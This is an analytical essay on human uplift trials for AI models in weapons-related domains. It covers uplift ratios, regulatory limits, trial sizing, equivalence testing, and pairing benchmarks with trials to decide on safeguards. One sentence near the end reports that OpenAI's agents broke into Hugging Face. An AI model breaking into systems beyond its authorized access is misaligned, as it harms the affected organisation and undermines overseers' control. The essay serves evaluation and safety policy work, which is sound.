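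Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a model that succeeds 40% of the time by itself. The uplift ratio is 3 (30/10) and the synergy ratio is 0.75 (30/40), so people using the model fall a quarter short of what it achieves alone. If they learned to use it well enough to match its 40%, the uplift ratio would rise to 4 without any change in the model. Even a good uplift trial needs a score for the model alone, because a developer that measured only uplift could not anticipate this rise.

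Training a model on the test is also less likely to inflate measured uplift than a benchmark score. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers scores higher, but those answers don't help a novice complete an experiment. This makes trials more accurate but not necessarily safer, because leaked benchmarks cause false alarms by making models look more dangerous than they are. A developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards would prefer a low result, and could get one by recruiting people who rarely use chatbots, giving the control group excellent resources, or testing too few people to detect an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to guard against this by reviewing each trial's methods, and registering them confidentially, before anyone collects data.

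### A review when the ratio is too high

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators set explicit limits on uplift. A regulator would have to review a model if its uplift ratio exceeded a set value, or if it had a kind of ability that earlier generations lacked. The safety institutes would keep secure records of the results and combine them across companies to spot trends. A common number would give companies less room to interpret words like "significant" and "meaningful" for themselves. Because exceeding the limit would lead only to a review, a false alarm would do little damage.

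The proposal doesn't specify a value, but Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. The highest of the nine published ratios they collected for harmful tasks is 2.5, for people planning with Claude Opus 4. A limit of 5 would therefore have triggered no reviews. A limit of 2 would have triggered reviews of Opus 4 and possibly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose two reported ratios for planning fall on either side of 2.

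The limit also determines how large the trials must be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 6% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 60 people per group to meet that standard for a fivefold increase, and about 585 for a doubling. A regulator that chose a limit of 5 because the trials would be affordable could accept a great deal of added risk.

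Ratios are also unreliable when almost nobody succeeds without the model. If no one in the control group succeeds and one person with the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability and give the model the highest level of scrutiny. But if the true success rate were 1% with or without the model, a trial the size of Active Site's would still produce an infinite ratio about a quarter of the time by chance. A limit in percentage points would avoid this problem, since one success among 77 people is a rise of only 1.3 points.

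The regulator would also have to choose what the ratio measures. Gupta and colleagues found that, in at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on new plans and revised plans. A single ratio for "planning" could have hidden both effects.

A more basic problem with the proposal is that a regulator can act on a ratio only after someone has measured it, so the limit would never apply to a developer that ran no trials. The rule would need another trigger to make the trial compulsory, and a benchmark score is the obvious candidate. Vaccaro and colleagues already lean this way, since they would use benchmark scores to estimate uplift between trials and still consider benchmarks essential.

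### Months for a trial, weeks for a model

Active Site's participants started laboratory work on 26 June 2025 and finished on 22 August. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the start. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR estimated that the whole project took more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

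Some of that delay is avoidable. A developer could act on its results before publishing them, and a team repeating the trial could reuse much of the preparation. But the team could not shorten the eight weeks of laboratory work much without changing what the trial measures, because participants need that time to fail, learn and try again.

Trials with written plans are faster, since participants need hours or days instead of weeks, but grading the plans takes much of the effort. The group sizes that Gupta and colleagues report imply about 700 plans, and experts assessed each one at least four times, making more than 2,800 assessments. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could provide first scores for experts to check, but researchers would need to test these for bias by comparing them with purely human grading.

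The Frontier Model Forum says developers can compare models' benchmark scores within days, and that testing whether a model has a particular skill that attackers lack takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. It gives no timescale for simulations with human participants, but calls them "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model.

No developer could run an uplift trial on every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Whether this is a problem depends on the safeguard. A developer can add output filters shortly before release, because people with few resources usually become a serious concern only once a model is widely available. But a well-equipped attacker could steal the weights during training, and a model that acts by itself could cause harm inside the company. The developer needs safeguards against those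 dangers before it has a finished model to test with volunteers, so it can't wait for a trial to trigger them.

One reply is to run trials on a schedule instead of for each release. The Forum suggests using them periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then applying the result to representative models. This would spread the cost, but a developer would still have to judge, probably using benchmarks, how much more capable its newest model was than the ones in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating a single trial as evidence about AI in general, because the result applies to one combination of model, task and users.

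Even a result for the right model goes out of date, because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. A trial that justified leaving safeguards off in January may no longer justify it in December. The Forum therefore advises developers to allow for later improvements or to treat their results as valid for a limited time.

### Small trials reward the wrong developer

Small trials often find no statistically significant difference between the groups. If a developer must add safeguards only after a significant result, it benefits from running a trial that is too small. The incentive reverses if the developer must instead show that uplift is below a limit, because a small trial has a wide confidence interval and will rarely show that.

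Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this second approach, known as equivalence testing, for any result that is not significant. They also warn that strict corrections for testing many measures at once, such as the Bonferroni correction that Amazon used, can hide real risks. They recommend reporting results with and without the Bonferroni correction.

### Experts may benefit first

A trial with novices could trigger safeguards too late. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new ability well before a novice does. If a developer waits until novices succeed in a trial, its models may already have been helping experts for several releases.

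Some past attackers had such training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had advanced degrees in science. A senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. People like these may lack one skill or piece of knowledge, which a model could supply even if it couldn't guide a beginner through the whole process.

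The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt an attack. A country with 100 million adults, including 100,000 trained biologists, would have about 100 novice attackers and an average of 0.1 expert attackers. To add as many successful attacks by experts as by novices, a model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by about 1,000 times as many percentage points as a novice's.

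This reply is a good reason to keep thresholds for novices, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. A small gain among experts could add little risk by itself but still be a useful warning that novices will soon gain too. An expert's attack could also do more harm than a novice's. Developers should therefore test both groups.

Expert trials are difficult partly because experts vary so much. The difference in performance between a biologist who has just finished a doctorate and one with 20 years in virology may be larger than the effect of giving either of them a model. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do two tasks of equal difficulty, one with the model and one without. Half the experts would use the model first, to balance out whatever they learn from the first task. If people's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, this design needs only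 about a fifth as many participants as separate groups would for the same precision. However, experts who use the model first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would make the model look less helpful.

### The task nobody may finish

A weapons trial cannot be fully realistic, however much funding it has. Gupta and colleagues write that researchers "cannot and must not permit execution of attack plans" outside a controlled setting. Trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring the danger described in the thresholds, but they still measure it indirectly.

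The Frontier Model Forum points out that laboratory trials also spare participants some obstacles an attacker would face, such as finding a laboratory and materials. If these obstacles stopped nine in ten attackers, with or without a model, a rise in success from 6% to 12% in the trial would correspond to a rise from 0.6% to 1.2% outside it. The ratio would still be 2, but the increase would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 6. If the model also helped attackers overcome those obstacles, the trial would understate the ratio.

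Finally, a rule based only on uplift would not cover harms that AI systems cause without a user, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Benchmarks to flag, trials to clear

Developers can use a benchmark to flag models that may be dangerous, then a trial to examine them more closely. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's account of how frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first, the "enabling capability threshold", if it has an ability that could enable extreme harm without added safeguards. The developer then assesses it more closely and may strengthen its basic protections. The second, the "acceptable training or deployment threshold", concerns whether the developer can train the model further or release it once the safeguards are in place.

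Benchmarks and tests of particular skills suit the enabling capability threshold because they are quick, and a developer can set them cautiously. Trials are more useful for the deployment threshold. If a company plans to offer its model only through its own service, volunteers can use the version with safeguards, which is what most attackers would get. If the company plans to publish the weights, volunteers should use a version without safeguards, because attackers could remove them.

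The developer should not wait for the trial before adding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that add safeguards strong enough for anything the tests are likely to find, then keep testing during a limited release. Trials can also improve the quick tests by showing what score on a narrow test goes with a real gain in a more realistic setting.

### One hundred invented models

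An invented example shows what the two steps can achieve. Of 100 models, ten are dangerous, meaning their uplift is at or above the limit. A benchmark flags 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones, or 45.5 in total.

Each flagged model then goes through a trial that detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly finds uplift in 5% of the harmless ones. The trials find uplift in 7.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, 9.4 in total. The other 36.1 get a null result.

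If a null result is enough to lift the safeguards, 1.9 dangerous models lose them, in addition to the 0.5 that the benchmark missed. About one in 19 models with a null result is dangerous, so lifting the safeguards makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is less than 18 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That assumption would be hard to defend for biological weapons. Trials with a 95% chance of detecting danger would reduce the 1.9 to about 0.5 but need roughly two-thirds more participants.

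A safer rule is to lift the safeguards only if the trial's whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit. A model exactly at the limit would pass this test about 2.5% of the time, and a more dangerous one less often. The trials would therefore wrongly clear at most about 0.2 of the 9.5 flagged dangerous models. The table assumes the trials are also large enough to clear 80% of the harmless models.

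| Rule | Trials | Dangerous models left without safeguards | Harmless models left with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score decides | None | 0.5 | 36 |
| Every model has a trial, and only a significant result triggers safeguards | 100 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Benchmark flags, and a null result lifts safeguards | 45.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Benchmark flags, and only an interval below the limit lifts safeguards | 45.5 | At most 0.7 | 7.2 |

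Replacing the benchmark with trials would leave four times as many dangerous models without safeguards. Using the benchmark to flag models and a trial's interval estimate to clear them would leave only slightly more dangerous models without safeguards than the benchmark alone, and would clear four in five of the harmless models that the benchmark flagged.

The table shows the outcome after the trials. If developers applied safeguards only after a trial confirmed the danger, all ten dangerous models would have no safeguards while the trials were running. Developers therefore have to apply safeguards when the benchmark flags a model, and keep them on 36 harmless models until those models' trials finish.

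The cost could be prohibitive. At Active Site's price, 45.5 trials would cost about $86 million, and trials large enough to clear most harmless models would cost considerably more. A developer might reasonably keep the safeguards on and skip the trial, especially if the safeguards are cheap to run and rarely block legitimate users.

The benchmark in the example also works better than most current biology benchmarks. If every leading model passes, the benchmark flags all of them and developers can't skip any trials. Developers would need harder tests that still separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and past trials to know which scores separate the two.

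### Would Active Site's result lift the safeguards?

Hong and colleagues estimated that the models of mid-2025 made success on a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that had set its limit at a fivefold increase could lift its safeguards, because the whole interval is below 5, but one that had set it at a doubling would keep them, because the interval includes 2. A rule that lifted safeguards after any null result would lift them in both cases.

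This interval applies to only one task, but an attacker would have to complete several. If gains multiply across three independent tasks, a 5-fold limit for the whole sequence allows only a 1.71-fold gain per task, since 1.71³ is about 5. At the interval's upper end of 2.62, the gain over three tasks would be 18-fold.

The gains do not seem to have multiplied that much in the trial, but a real project would involve more steps. Before seeing the results, a developer should therefore set its uplift limit for the whole threat, then work out how much uplift that allows on the trial task.

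Even a clear result from this trial would apply only to models from mid-2025. To lift safeguards on a newer model, a developer would need a new trial, or good evidence that the newer model helps people no more than the tested ones did.

### Evidence by domain and decision

The table shows which evidence best suits each decision. Safeguards should be applied at the earliest credible warning and removed only after stronger evidence. In cyber and AI research, trials with people are mainly useful for narrower questions.

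| Domain | Decision | Most suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Protect the weights during training | Automated tests at checkpoints, with a margin for error |
| Known biological weapons | Switch safeguards on | Benchmarks and tests of skills that novices lack |
| Known biological weapons | Lift safeguards | A laboratory trial with novices, with the whole interval below the limit |
| Novel biological weapons | Switch safeguards on | Trials that compare the model's help with a specialist's, or expert judgement until such trials exist |
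| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Switch safeguards on | Separate tests for each domain, with expert review |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Lift safeguards | Trials with written plans, and harmless practical tasks where they exist, with the whole interval below the limit |
| Cyberattacks | Switch safeguards on | What the model can do alone against realistic, isolated targets |
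| Cyberattacks | Check that safeguards work | A trial with skilled people using the version planned for release |
| Automated AI research | Prepare safeguards early | The share of research tasks that the model completes alone, checked against projects done without it |
| Automated AI research | Catch a missed warning | The observed pace of AI progress |
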